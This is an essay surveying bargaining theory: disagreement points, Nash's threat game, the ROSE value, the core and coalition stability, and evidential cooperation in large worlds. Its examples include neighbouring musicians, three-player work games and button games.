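### Acting alone or going elsewhere

The simplest assumption is that, without a deal, each party would pursue its own values. Treutlein considers this a plausible default for agents who cannot communicate, because they would act this way if nobody's choice were evidence about anyone else's. The outcome is also easy to work out when values are additively separable, since the best way to serve one's own values then doesn't depend on what the others do. But this default leaves out side deals, which can leave a third party with less than it would get under the default.

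A party may also have an outside option, such as a job offer from another firm. The haggling model in which Dana and Eli take turns proposing how to divide a dollar suggests that this option should not be treated as the disagreement point, because it only sets a minimum for the party's share. When Dana goes first, she offers Eli 29 cents and he accepts. If he could get 20 cents from somebody else, she would have no reason to offer more than 29, because she knows he prefers 29 cents to 20. If he could get 40 cents elsewhere, she would have to offer him 40, but no more.

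Using the option as Eli's disagreement point would instead raise his share, even though he would never take the option. With rapid offers, his patience gives him 32 percent of what is left after both parties receive their disagreement payoffs, so an option worth 20 cents would increase his share from 32 cents to about 46.

The outside option has so little effect in the haggling model because taking it ends the talks. If Eli had some other income that lasted only as long as the talks, delay would hurt him less, and even a small income would improve his deal. In this model, the disagreement point should therefore be what the parties get while the talks continue. Experimenters have tested the prediction on people, but the argument is weaker for agents who never haggle, because they have no talks to prolong or leave.

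### Nash's threat game

In a 1953 paper, Nash let the parties choose the disagreement point themselves. Each party first commits to a threat, which is an action it will take if the talks fail. The two threats together determine what both would get without a deal, and Nash's rule divides the gains from there. Since both parties know this, each chooses the threat that will lead to the best final deal for itself. They have reached a threat point when neither can get a better deal by changing its own threat. Nash showed that with two parties such a point always exists and is unique.

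Treutlein gives an example with two players, here called Ruth and Carl. Ruth chooses a row and Carl a column, and her payoff comes first. (Treutlein's labels suggest that the columns belong to the player whose payoff comes first, but the threat makes sense only the other way round.)

| | Carl helps | Carl looks after himself | Carl attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth helps | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Ruth looks after herself | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

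Without the last column, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if they don't cooperate. If that is the outcome without a deal, both help under Nash's rule, and each gets 4.

Now suppose Carl commits to attacking if the talks fail. Ruth's best response is to commit to looking after herself, which makes the threat point −3 for her and 2 for him. If they both help, they gain 7 and 2 over that point, and the product is 14. They can get a larger product by both helping a quarter of the time, and having Ruth help while Carl looks after himself the rest of the time. Ruth then gets 2.5 and Carl gets 4.75. Their gains are 5.5 and 2.75, with a product of about 15.1, which is the largest possible. (Treutlein gives the solution as 5.5 and 2.75 because he measures it from the threat point.)

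Ruth would have been better off if nobody had negotiated, because she would have got 3. Carl's threat works because carrying it out, instead of looking after himself, would leave him only 1 unit worse off but would leave her 6 units worse off.

Nash also derived this solution from axioms. Under one axiom he added, a party never gets a better deal by losing some of its options. Under another, for each party, there is some way to limit both sides to one threat each without improving that party's deal.

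Diffractor (2022) argues in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that extra options can hurt the agent who has them. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one car has never had a steering wheel, any sensible opponent will swerve, so the driver who can't steer does well. If that driver were given a steering wheel, the opponent would start demanding that they take turns swerving.

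Diffractor mainly worries that threat points reward people for inventing ways to hurt each other. If the parties can pay each other, each gets half of the largest possible total, plus half of the difference between its own disagreement payoff and the other's. A party that finds a way to do $1,000 worth of harm at no cost to itself can therefore demand $500 for not doing it.

Treutlein has further doubts about threat points because people often can't credibly commit to an action they would not want to carry out, and because rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion. He expects threats to matter even less between distant agents, who never actually make any.

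Some of Diffractor's readers defended threat points. One argued that agents are free to choose any policy, and that never swerving is a good policy if it makes the other driver swerve. The same reader suggested that the disagreement point should be what actually happens when talks fail, since otherwise a party might prefer a breakdown to the deal. But the reader added that when people avoid a conflict, nobody observes what would have happened in it.

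### The pianist and the trumpeter

An early attempt to apply this theory to ethics shows how much the disagreement point can matter. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite (1955) imagined two neighbors, a classical pianist and a jazz trumpeter, who can hear each other play. Luke, the pianist, likes playing alone best, then listening to Matthew's trumpet, then silence, and likes both playing at once least. Matthew also likes playing alone best and listening second best, but he prefers both playing at once to silence.

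Braithwaite had to put Luke's and Matthew's utilities on a common scale. According to Patrick Suppes's *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1958), Braithwaite did this by comparing two strategies for each man. The cautious strategy makes a man's own worst possible result as good as it can be, and the other strategy limits how well his neighbour can do. Braithwaite assumed that if one man stays cautious and the other switches from the first strategy to the second, the man who switches gains the same amount whether he is Luke or Matthew.

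The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* gives a set of utilities for the two men. Braithwaite's assumption means multiplying Matthew's by 1.2, which leads to these values:

| Who plays | Luke | Matthew | Luke minus Matthew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Luke | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Only Matthew | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| Both | 0 | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Neither | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |

Braithwaite's next step, taken from Howard Raiffa, treats the last column as a contest in which Luke tries to maximize the difference and Matthew tries to minimize it. Each does best by playing his instrument, whatever the other does, so both play and the difference is −0.13. The arbitrator then looks for the best arrangement with the same difference, which gives both men equal gains over what they get when both play. Out of every 43 evenings, Luke plays alone on 17 and Matthew plays alone on 26, and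 each man gains about 0.70.

If the disagreement point were silence, the same calculation would give Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17. Matthew gets the larger share when the disagreement point is both men playing at once, because the din bothers him less than it bothers Luke. But neither man would want to carry out the threat to play over the other, since each would rather listen than join in if the other is already playing.

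Other rules don't help Luke if the din remains the disagreement point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, Nash's rule would give him one evening in 14, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule four in 11.

John Rawls rejected this kind of reasoning about justice. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes him as saying that "To persons according to their threat advantage" is not the basis of political justice. Rawls thought that a fair agreement must remove the bargaining advantages people get from history, wealth, political power or natural talent. He was writing about the basic principles of a society, so someone could accept his view and still let neighbours bargain over their evenings. But even between neighbours, it is hard to see why Luke should play less because he suffers more from the noise.

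Braithwaite's split still has some merit. An arbitrator's advice is useless if one side would rather risk having no deal than follow it, and Matthew has less to fear from a breakdown. There is also a reason to give Matthew more evenings that doesn't depend on threats. On the common scale, listening to Matthew is 0.5 better for Luke than his worst outcome, while listening to Luke is only 0.27 better for Matthew than his own worst outcome. If they played equal numbers of evenings, Luke would therefore gain more from listening than Matthew would.

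That argument relies on the common scale, which Suppes found doubtful. Braithwaite defended his unit mainly with the geometry of a parabola, and Suppes didn't expect two quarrelling musicians to find this persuasive. But he admired the attempt to solve an actual moral problem with mathematics. He thought the calculation would have seemed less absurd if it had involved a labour union and a corporation.

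### Taking coercion out of the baseline

David Gauthier tried to derive morality from what self-interested people would agree to, but he didn't want them to profit from coercion. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the bargainers must already respect the Lockean proviso, which forbids making others worse off except where this is necessary to avoid becoming worse off oneself. Being worse off here means faring worse than one would have without the other party. The bargainers then divide the gains by a rule that, for two parties, is the same as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

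The proviso rules out Ben robbing Ana, because she would have her $20 if he didn't exist and he doesn't need to rob her to keep his own. The disagreement point is therefore $20 each, and they split the $100 equally. The proviso also seems to rule out Carl's attack, which hurts Ruth and leaves Carl worse off than if he had looked after himself.

The proviso is harder to apply to the musicians. If either man had no neighbour, he could play every evening in peace, but they can't both do so next door to each other. Each seems entitled to play even though it disturbs the other, because stopping would make him worse off than if he lived alone. Joining in once the other has started is different, because it makes both worse off. So the proviso probably rules out both playing at once as the disagreement point, but it doesn't determine who may play when they disagree.

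It is also hard to explain why purely self-interested people would respect the proviso before they have agreed on anything. Gauthier answers that others will refuse to cooperate with people who try coercion, so coercers lose the gains from cooperation. This works only if people can recognise coercers and bear the loss from turning them away. Ana could punish Ben only by giving up $30 and ending up with nothing.

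The proviso also leaves in place inequalities that did not come from robbery. If Ben could earn $40 alone because he had inherited better tools, and Ana could earn nothing alone, all three rules would again give him $70 and her $30. Barry's objection applies to this deal as much as to the one based on robbery.

### A rule that resists threats

Diffractor first suggested measuring gains from an equilibrium, where each party's action is its best response to the other's. If the talks failed, both parties would then want to do what they had said they would. Ruth and Carl would start from 3 each, and Carl's attack would not count. But many games have more than one equilibrium. In Braithwaite's story, Luke playing alone is one and Matthew playing alone is another, so the men would have to bargain over which to start from.

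Diffractor's next proposal was the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It assumes that the parties can pay each other. The party that moves first could commit to an action, then pay the second party just enough to choose the response that gives them the largest total possible after that action, rather than the response that is best for the second party alone. Instead, the second party offers the first mover the most it could get this way, in return for doing whatever produces the largest total of all, and keeps the rest. Each party's ROSE value is the average of what it gets when it goes first and when it goes second.

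Suppose Ruth's and Carl's payoffs are in dollars, and Carl goes first. If he commits to looking after himself, Ruth can get $3 by doing the same. Helping him would give her only $2 but raise their total from $6 to $7, so Carl pays her $1 to help and ends up with $4. If he commits to attacking, their largest possible total is −$1, and Ruth can limit her loss to $3 without any payment from him. Carl could then get at most $2, so he does better by not attacking.

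Ruth can now promise Carl his $4 if they both help, which raises the total to $8 and leaves $4 for her. They get the same amounts if she goes first, so their ROSE values are $4 each. Nash's threat game, with payments allowed, would give Ruth $1.50 and Carl $6.50.

The ROSE value stays the same if every party receives a button that can destroy any amount of another party's utility without losing any of its own. Pressing the button lowers total utility and what the victim could get by acting selfishly by the same amount. The first mover can extract the difference between these two quantities, so the amount it can extract doesn't change. The rule also guarantees each party at least as much as it could secure by itself, whatever the others did.

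If the parties can't pay each other, a version of the rule uses the disagreement point only to limit what each may demand. Carl's favourite outcome gives Ruth 2 and him 5. She prefers that to a breakdown whether a breakdown would give her 1 or −3, so he gains nothing by making a breakdown worse for her. But this version can have several solutions. Ruth and Carl could each get 4, or either could get 3.5 and the other 4.25, and they would then have to choose among the three.

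The ROSE value gives odd results when one party can act and the other can only pay. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. The rule lets the customer have it for a cent, because the baker's best alternative is worth nothing. The baker could avoid this by agreeing on a price before baking, but under the rule, the customer's need for his cooperation does not by itself entitle him to a share of the gain. Diffractor proved that this is the only rule that satisfies a set of plausible axioms when one party can only pay, but had no fully satisfactory proof for the case where both parties can act.

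The rule also doesn't stop every threat. The destructive buttons do the same damage whatever the victim does, but most real threats are conditional. If Carl could invent an action that hurt Ruth unless she gave in, he could improve his deal by going first with that action. His benefit would depend on what he gained from her giving in, not on how badly he could hurt her, so he would at least have no reason to keep making the threat more severe.

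### When is an offer a threat?

Suppose Matthew offers not to play his trumpet tonight if Luke pays him $20. If Matthew would otherwise have practised, this is a fair trade. If he would otherwise have gone out, and stays home only to get the money, it is extortion. The offer and the payment are the same in both cases. As Treutlein notes, telling extortion from a fair trade requires an assumption about the default outcome. Defining the baseline as "what would happen without extortion" is therefore circular unless there is some other way to decide the default.

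One way to identify a threat is to ask what Matthew would do if Luke could not pay him. This test catches many threats, including Carl's attack, but Matthew might take up late-night practice to be paid for stopping, and even learn to enjoy it, so that he would then do it without any prospect of payment. One of Diffractor's readers had a similar worry, that using equilibria as disagreement points gives agents a reason to change their preferences before they bargain.

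Gauthier's proviso compares Luke's situation with a world without Matthew, which leads to other mistakes. Someone who bids against me for a house makes me worse off than if they didn't exist, but they aren't extorting anything. A rule in the musicians' building against playing after ten o'clock would settle the matter, but only by fixing what each man is entitled to before they bargain.

Conditional threats aren't always extortion. A householder who promises to fight any burglar is threatening to hurt someone unless they do what he wants, but most people call this defence because they think the burglar should stay out by default. A bargaining rule that ignored every conditional threat would ignore this one too, and might give the burglar a better deal.

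Parties who disagree about the baseline can still limit what anyone gains by exaggerating. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and artificial intelligence, suggested a method for cases where one party proposes a division and the other can only accept or refuse. Suppose Ben thinks that $100 should be split equally, and Ana offers him $40. If he accepts with a probability slightly below five sixths, she can expect slightly less than $50, so she gains nothing by asking for $60. If she sincerely believes her offer is fair, they will still usually make a deal. Ben does not need to know whether she is sincere or greedy. But the method deters greedy offers only if she expects him to use it, and both sides may race to commit first.

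### Threats and future moral trade

Threats could matter much more if groups with different moral views bargain over how to use the resources of many galaxies. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say they think the gains from such moral trade could be enormous. For example, people with conventional values might want a utopia in the Milky Way, while a small group of utilitarians wants to create as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. If the utilitarians got all the other galaxies, both groups could have nearly the best future they can imagine. Advanced AI might make such trades easier by finding mutually beneficial deals and enforcing contracts.

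But the same differences in values create opportunities for extortion. If Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would be without her. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion, even if nobody carries out a threat.

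Threats that people do carry out could be worse still. Suppose a unit of resources spent on carrying out threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. Spending 1 percent of all resources that way would then outweigh the good done by the other 99 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if even a small but meaningful share of resources goes to executed threats, a mostly great future is likely only on a narrow range of moral views. These views hold that there is a limit to how good the world can be, that good and bad things count towards a single total, and that bad things don't weigh much more heavily than good ones.

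The two philosophers say that they haven't studied threats in depth. Little has been published on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They still conclude that it is worth trying hard to prevent threats that destroy value, even if this requires some sacrifices. A legal system might prevent such threats, but they aren't sure that all groups would agree to one or that it would last. A group that expected to gain from threats would want something in return for giving them up, and how much it could demand would again depend on what would happen without an agreement.

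## Can some parties do better by leaving others out?

Two parties can only make a deal or not make one. When there are three, two of them can also make a deal that leaves out the third. A division of the gains can therefore make everyone better off than no deal would, yet still be rejected by two parties who can do better by themselves.

Players 1 and 2 can do better than the equal-gains division of Oesterheld's cakes by leaving player 3 out. That division gives them utilities of 4.57 each. If player 1 instead swapped his strawberry cake for two of player 2's vanilla cakes, he would have three vanilla cakes, worth 6 to him, and she would have one cake of each flavour, worth 5 to her. Player 3 would have only the strawberry cake he started with. Under the Nash division, players 1 and 2 get 4.83 and 6.67, and no two players can both do better by trading only with each other. The same is true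 of the Kalai-Smorodinsky division under Kıbrıs's definition of a party's largest possible gain, but not under Treutlein's.

An outcome is stable if no subgroup could make all its members better off by acting on its own. Game theorists call the set of stable outcomes the core.

Sometimes the core is empty. If three people divide a dollar by majority vote, any two of them can take all of it. If two agree on 50 cents each, the third can offer one of them 60 cents to switch sides, and the person who loses out can then make a better offer. This never ends, because under any division some two people have less than a dollar between them. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025) gives an example of a similar cycle among three agents. When agents 1 and 3 pair up, 3 leaves for 2. Agent 2 then leaves for 1, and 1 leaves for 3.

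### What will the others do?

A group that thinks about leaving has to guess how the others will act without it. The guess hardly matters with the cakes, since nobody cares what anyone else eats, but it can matter a lot with pollution.

Suppose each of three countries can cut its pollution. A cut costs the country that makes it 4 and is worth 3 to each of the three countries. No country would make a cut alone. Two countries that cooperate would both make cuts, because each cut is worth 6 to the pair. Each of them would get 6 − 4 = 2, while the third would get 6 without making a cut. If all three make cuts, each gets 9 − 4 = 5.

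A country that expects the other two to keep cooperating would rather leave, because it would get 6 instead of 5. No agreement can give all three countries 6, so on this assumption the core is empty. But if each country expects the others to stop cooperating when it leaves, it expects to get 0 by leaving, and the agreement among all three is stable.

*Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) lists the usual assumptions about how outsiders respond when a group leaves. Under the α and β assumptions, outsiders do whatever hurts the departing group most. Under γ they all act alone, and under δ they all band together. Leaving is more attractive under δ than under γ if the group benefits when outsiders join forces, as in the pollution example, and less attractive if it suffers.

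The choice of assumption also matters in more realistic models. *The w-value* (2025) notes that its pollution-control game has a stable agreement under γ. In *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024), a game between firms always has a stable outcome under γ, but has none under δ if there are enough firms.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let each group assign probabilities to what the outsiders might do. A country in the pollution example should stay in the agreement if it thinks the chance that the other two would keep cooperating without it is below five sixths. They prove that in some games of this kind an equal division remains stable as the number of players grows, provided that groups increasingly doubt that outsiders will form large coalitions, and by enough. That doubt seems reasonable, since large groups find it harder to coordinate. But these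 beliefs can be wrong, so an agreement could be stable only because a member is mistaken about what would happen if it left.

### A partner who cannot help

Treutlein gives an example in which the Nash solution is unstable whatever the outsider does. The three players, here called Nora, Omar and Pia, each choose what to work on, and each player's payoff is the sum of what they get from all three players' work.

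| Action | Nora gets | Omar gets | Pia gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora works for herself | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Omar works for himself | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Nora or Omar works for the two of them | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Nora or Omar works for all three | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pia works for herself | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Pia works for the other two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Without a deal, Nora, Omar and Pia each get 3. Under Nash's rule, Nora and Omar spend a third of their time working for the two of them and the rest working for all three, while Pia works only for herself. Nora and Omar then get 4.33 each and Pia gets 5.67, so she gains twice as much from the deal as either of them.

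The rule favours Pia because the others can help her a lot while giving up little. When Nora and Omar switch from working for the two of them to working for all three, each loses 1 and Pia gains 4. But they could get 5 each by leaving her out, and Pia can do nothing to prevent it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has the same problem, since it also gives Pia the largest gain. Even equal gains would give each player only 4.6, less than the 5 that Nora and Omar can each get without her.

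This game has a nonempty core, which includes the outcome in which Nora and Omar get 5 each and Pia gets 3. But every outcome in the core gives Pia exactly 3, so she gains nothing from cooperation.

Treutlein's worry about parties that contribute little but gain a lot is reasonable from Nora and Omar's point of view, but a stable agreement isn't necessarily fair. Pia may be unable to help through no fault of her own, and someone who wants to favour the weak could think she should get even more than 5.67. The example shows only that Nora and Omar would need some reason beyond this one bargain to give her that much.

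### A third party who loses

Cooperation between two parties can also harm a third. In another of Treutlein's examples, Pia benefits when Nora and Omar work separately, just as a café between two rival shops benefits from the customers their advertising brings in.

| Action | Nora gets | Omar gets | Pia gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora works for herself | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Omar works for himself | 0 | 5 | 5 |
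| Nora or Omar works for the two of them | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Nora or Omar works for all three | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Pia works for herself | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If nobody cooperates, Nora and Omar get 5 each and Pia gets 15. They can all do better if Nora and Omar work for all three, which gives them 6 each and Pia 17. But Nora and Omar can get 8 each by working for just the two of them, which leaves Pia with 5.

Nora and Omar will therefore reject anything that gives each of them less than 8. Pia will reject anything below 15 if she expects the other two to work separately when she stays out. No plan satisfies all of them, because Nora and Omar can both get 8 only by doing nothing for Pia. Even if the three could transfer utility like money, their claims would add up to 31, but the largest total they can produce is 29.

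So the core is empty if everyone assumes that outsiders will pursue only their own values. Treutlein takes this as a strong argument against using the outcome without any cooperation as the disagreement point. Pia's claim to 15 looks weak because it relies on Nora and Omar not cooperating with each other, although they have good reason to.

### When a stable outcome exists

Treutlein's remedy is to let outsiders form any groups and adopt any plan that is Pareto optimal for their own group, as long as they don't hurt anyone merely as a threat. A group that acts alone can then count on only the least that each outsider might do for it under such a plan. Pia can count on nothing from Nora and Omar, so she can claim only the 5 she produces herself. The outcome that gives Nora and Omar 8 each and Pia 5 is now stable.

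He proves that under this assumption a stable outcome always exists if values are additively separable. The proof combines the deals that different subgroups could make. Suppose each of three people is assigned a payoff, and any two of them could secure their assigned payoffs by making a deal. Each person can then split their time equally between their parts in the two deals that include them.

Nora gets half of what her deal with Omar would have produced for her, and half of what her deal with Pia would have. Omar and Pia spend the rest of their time on their own deal, which leaves Nora out, but they still do at least as much for her as the worst case she had allowed for. Nora therefore gets at least the amount listed for her, and Omar and Pia get at least the amounts listed for them. So the three together can deliver whatever the separate pairs could have promised.

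The full proof does the same for any set of overlapping groups, with suitable shares of each person's time. It then applies Herbert Scarf's 1967 theorem that a stable outcome exists whenever claims can be combined in this way. The argument requires additive separability so that the benefits from each person's work add up. It fails if Pia counts on 15, because while Nora and Omar carry out their own deal, they do less for her than she had assumed.

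The theorem doesn't determine which stable outcome to choose. Treutlein suggests setting the disagreement point at what each party could secure alone, on his cautious assumption. That is 3 each in the game where Pia cannot help, and 5 each in the game where she loses. He presents this as a way to get a stable solution, but Nash's rule still doesn't produce one in either game. It gives 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67 in the first game, as before, and 7, 7 and 11 in the second, where Nora and Omar could have 8 each. The new disagreement point ensures only that some stable outcome gives every party at least what it could secure alone.

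The parties could guarantee stability by starting from an outcome in the core, since any deal at least as good for everyone is also in the core. But to choose that starting point, they would first have to settle most of their disagreements.

### Three buttons

Finnveden describes a game in which two players gain by directly harming a third. Player *i* has a button that takes $1 each from *i* and *k* and gives $3 to *j*. Player *j* has one that takes $1 each from *j* and *k* and gives $3 to *i*. Player *k* has one that takes $1 from *k* and gives $1 each to *i* and *j*. The players can also send each other money.

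If *i* and *j* press their buttons, each gains $2 and *k* loses $2. If all three press, *i* and *j* gain $3 each and *k* loses $3. To keep everyone content, *i* and *j* would need at least $2 each and *k* at least nothing, for a total of $4. Pressing all three buttons yields a total of only $3, so no transfers among them can satisfy everyone.

Finnveden suggests that agents in unequal positions might all follow a procedure that looks for a joint policy that benefits everyone. But agent *i* may be tempted to cooperate with *j* and ignore *k*. She can reason that if she does this, *j* will probably do the same, and *j*'s cooperation is all she needs. Finnveden thinks *k* is more likely to be left out than included, unless the game is part of a larger setting in which it matters that people treat each other fairly.

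If *i* and *j* are going to press their buttons anyway, *k* may still reduce his loss by pressing his own. Suppose he presses and each of them sends him 75 cents. He then loses $1.50 instead of $2, and *i* and *j* gain $2.25 each instead of $2. But pressing costs him $1, so it pays only if it raises the probability of the transfers by at least about 67 percentage points.

The usual argument for superrational cooperation also works against *k*, since he would like his refusal to be evidence that others will refuse too. If there is at least a one in four chance that *i* and *j* would refuse when he refuses, he can expect to lose no more than $1.50 by refusing. Players who know that *k* will help also have more to gain from pressing their buttons. Finnveden leaves open whether *k* could reasonably expect his help to bring him a transfer.

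Gauthier's proviso forbids *i* and *j*'s deal in this game, but it allows Nora and Omar's deal, which deprives Pia of the benefits of their separate work. Pia gets 5 when Nora and Omar cooperate, the same as she would get in a world without them. But *i* and *j* take $2 from *k*, who would lose nothing in a world without them. If *i* and *j* respected the proviso, all three could press their buttons and gain $1 each after transfers.

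### Helping those who cannot help back

Oesterheld argues for including even parties who can give nothing in return, because a superrational agent can receive help from agents other than the ones she helps, as with Chi and Aldred's three agents.

In one example, people on a long list can each either keep $2 or give $5 to the next person. Nobody can repay the person who helped them. But if they reason alike and don't know their places on the list, they should all give, because everyone except the first person then gets $5 instead of $2. If they do know their places, cooperation can break down. Nobody gives to the first person, so she does best by keeping her $2. The second person can foresee this and keep his too, and the same reasoning can continue down the list.

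Oesterheld also argues that excluding others is evidence that others will exclude us. Someone who looks for membership rules that favour her should expect similar reasoners to look for rules that favour them. He considers it safe to exclude only agents who don't cooperate superrationally, since no superrational agent has to worry about being excluded by this rule. He even warns against ignoring values just because they are hard to serve, for example when the effect of helping depends on what everyone else does.

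This could give Nora and Omar a reason to include Pia. Suppose Nora's values have supporters in many places, some of them in Pia's position, and her choice determines what everyone else does. If the weak party is included under Nash's rule, her values lose 0.67 whenever their supporter is in a strong position and gain 2.67 whenever their supporter is in the weak one. Inclusion is then better for her values overall if their supporter is in the weak position in more than a fifth of these games.

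If Nora knows that her values are always in a strong position, the argument no longer gives her a reason to include weaker parties. She could exclude everyone who has nothing to offer and be as sure that this rule won't exclude her as Oesterheld's cooperators are that their rule won't exclude them. His case for wide inclusion is therefore most persuasive for agents who don't know how strong their position is compared with others'.

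It also depends on how similarly agents with different values reason. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) sketches a model in which agents correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. If that is right, Nora's decision to help Pia is mostly evidence that others with Nora's values will make the same sacrifice, and much weaker evidence that anyone else will help those values in return.

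### The cost of a wider circle

In his second post for CLR, Gloor gives a more practical reason for limiting membership. Including more value systems gives more agents a reason to help one's own, but each agent then has a smaller share of its attention to give. In his view, the gains come from shared priorities and from each party doing what it is relatively good at, not from large numbers.

Finding out what unfamiliar values require also takes work. Suppose somebody has 100 hours and needs 10 to learn how to serve each new value system. If she serves three, she has 70 hours left for useful work, but if she serves nine, she has only 10. Gloor agrees that an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would include everyone, because it could find every opportunity for trade without effort. He recommends that people cooperate mostly with value systems they already know well, and make sure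 to include those that promise large gains.

Distant agents may still get help. If people on Earth mostly serve the values they know, that is evidence that civilisations elsewhere will do the same with theirs. Gloor expects agents to form overlapping clusters around shared priorities, and some to also serve values outside their cluster when they are unusually well placed to do so.

His rule is easier to defend than leaving Pia out because she is weak, since agents with any values can follow it and most can expect to benefit. But it does little for values that are rare everywhere. To make up for this, Gloor suggests that people occasionally pick an unfamiliar value system at random and learn how to serve it.

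## Can an unequal deal hold when the parties cannot communicate or enforce it?

If Omar breaks a contract with Nora, she can sue him or stop doing her own part. Agents who can never interact have neither remedy. In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), a deal holds only if each party believes that its own compliance is evidence that the others will comply too.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) differs from acausal trade, in which each agent tries to simulate the other and helps only if the other helps in return. Chi and Aldred draw this distinction in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), a list of objections and replies that accompanies their explainer. According to a comment on the list, agents in an acausal trade usually want to verify that the other is cooperating, but agents who rely on ECL do not.

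Without a contract, a deal can rest on each party's belief that the other is more likely to cooperate if it cooperates itself. Finnveden measures this belief in percentage points. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3. Alice thinks Bob is 50 points more likely to pay if she pays, and Bob thinks the same about her. Alice can then expect 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 more if she pays than if she doesn't. This gain is the same whether the chance that Bob pays rises from 10 to 60 percent or from 45 to 95 percent. The 50 points are Alice's perceived influence over Bob, although nothing she does affects him.

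### Choosing a procedure instead of an act

In that game, Bob's paying obviously corresponds to Alice's paying. In Oesterheld's cake problem, player 1 could not tell which of player 2's acts corresponded to his own act of sending strawberry cake. Finnveden suggests that both players face the same choice about how to decide. "I will look for a deal that is good for all of us and do my part in it" describes the same choice for both players, whatever they own.

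In its ideal form, the procedure searches for a joint policy that every party has a reason to follow. Alice must expect her values to do better if she follows the policy than if she just pursues them directly, given how much she thinks following it raises the chance that others will too. Everyone else must expect the same for their own values, given how much they think their choices influence others. The policy should also be easy to coordinate on. It should waste no possible gains, as judged by the parties' own beliefs, and divide the gains fairly. It should also either stand out as an obvious choice or still work if others settle on slightly different policies.

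Finnveden argues for following the procedure because it never requires Alice to do anything she expects to be bad for her values, and this reason doesn't depend on her particular situation. If the argument persuades her, it will probably persuade others who reason as she does. This makes her perceived influence high, which allows the procedure to find more deals. The reasoning is circular, as conventions often are, because the procedure is worth following only if others follow it, and they will follow it only if they think it is worth following.

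The procedure requires a fair division of the gains but does not specify which division is fair. If player 2 thinks Nash's rule is fair and player 3 thinks equal gains are, both can follow the procedure faithfully and arrive at different policies. Once the players know the division, they can use the procedure to work out which acts correspond to each other, but they still need a bargaining rule to choose the division. Finnveden admits that some players could also adopt a different procedure that favours them more, as *i* and *j* might do in the game with three buttons.

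Chi and Aldred rely on a simpler version of the same idea. They think many agents will find it natural to commit to doing their best, from now on, for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with in this way. Agents with very different options face a similar choice about whether to make this commitment, so one agent making it is evidence that others do too.

A commenter doubts that such a commitment would hold. Suppose Alice makes it today, and next year she can do something that is much better for other people's values than for her own. Her decision then will be evidence of what similar agents do in similar situations, but it may not be evidence of whether others made the commitment today. If it isn't, she has no reason to keep hers. She could make herself keep it by changing what she cares about, perhaps by spending her time among people with different values. The commenter would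 be wary of making irreversible changes based on such a complicated argument.

### How much influence does a deal need?

In Finnveden's unequal case, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount he likes. Both must act before they see what the other does, and each again has a perceived influence of 50 points.

If Bob's part is to send *x* dollars, Alice expects to gain 0.5*x* − 1 dollars by doing her part, and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − *x* dollars by doing his. Both gains are positive only if *x* is between $2 and $2.50. At $2.33, each expects to gain about $0.17, and Finnveden thinks this equal division may be the most natural choice. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, applied to these gains, would both set the payment at $2.25.

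With a contract, Alice and Bob could agree on any payment between $1 and $5, and $3 would give each of them a gain of $2. Without a contract, Bob would refuse to pay $3 for something worth $2.50 to him. At $2.33, each party's own choice is worth the same amount to it, but the gains from the deal are unequal. If both do their part, Alice ends up $1.33 better off than with no deal, and Bob $2.67.

The same reasoning leads to a general condition. Suppose Alice gives up *l*₁ to provide Bob with a gain of *g*₂, and Bob gives up *l*₂ to provide Alice with a gain of *g*₁. Let *c*₁₂ be Alice's perceived influence over Bob and *c*₂₁ his over her. Bob can multiply his contribution by any positive number *k*, which changes both his cost and Alice's gain in proportion. Alice benefits if *c*₁₂*kg*₁ is greater than *l*₁, and Bob benefits if *c*₂₁*g*₂ is greater than *kl*₂. So *k* must be above *l*₁/(*c*₁₂*g*₁)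 and below *c*₂₁*g*₂/*l*₂. There is room between these limits exactly when

*c*₁₂ × *c*₂₁ × (*g*₁/*l*₂) × (*g*₂/*l*₁) > 1.

The last two factors are the benefit each party can provide per unit of cost to itself. In the example, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 5 = 1.25. If both influences were 40 points instead of 50, the product would fall to 0.8, and Alice would need more than $2.50 while Bob would pay less than $2.

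Rescaling either party's utility function doesn't change the product, so Alice and Bob don't need a common scale to find out whether a deal is possible. They need one only if they want to divide the gains equally. But the condition assumes that at least one of them can adjust how much to give. If Bob had to send either $4 or nothing, he would send nothing, unless he could use a lottery that gave Alice a 58 percent chance of the $4.

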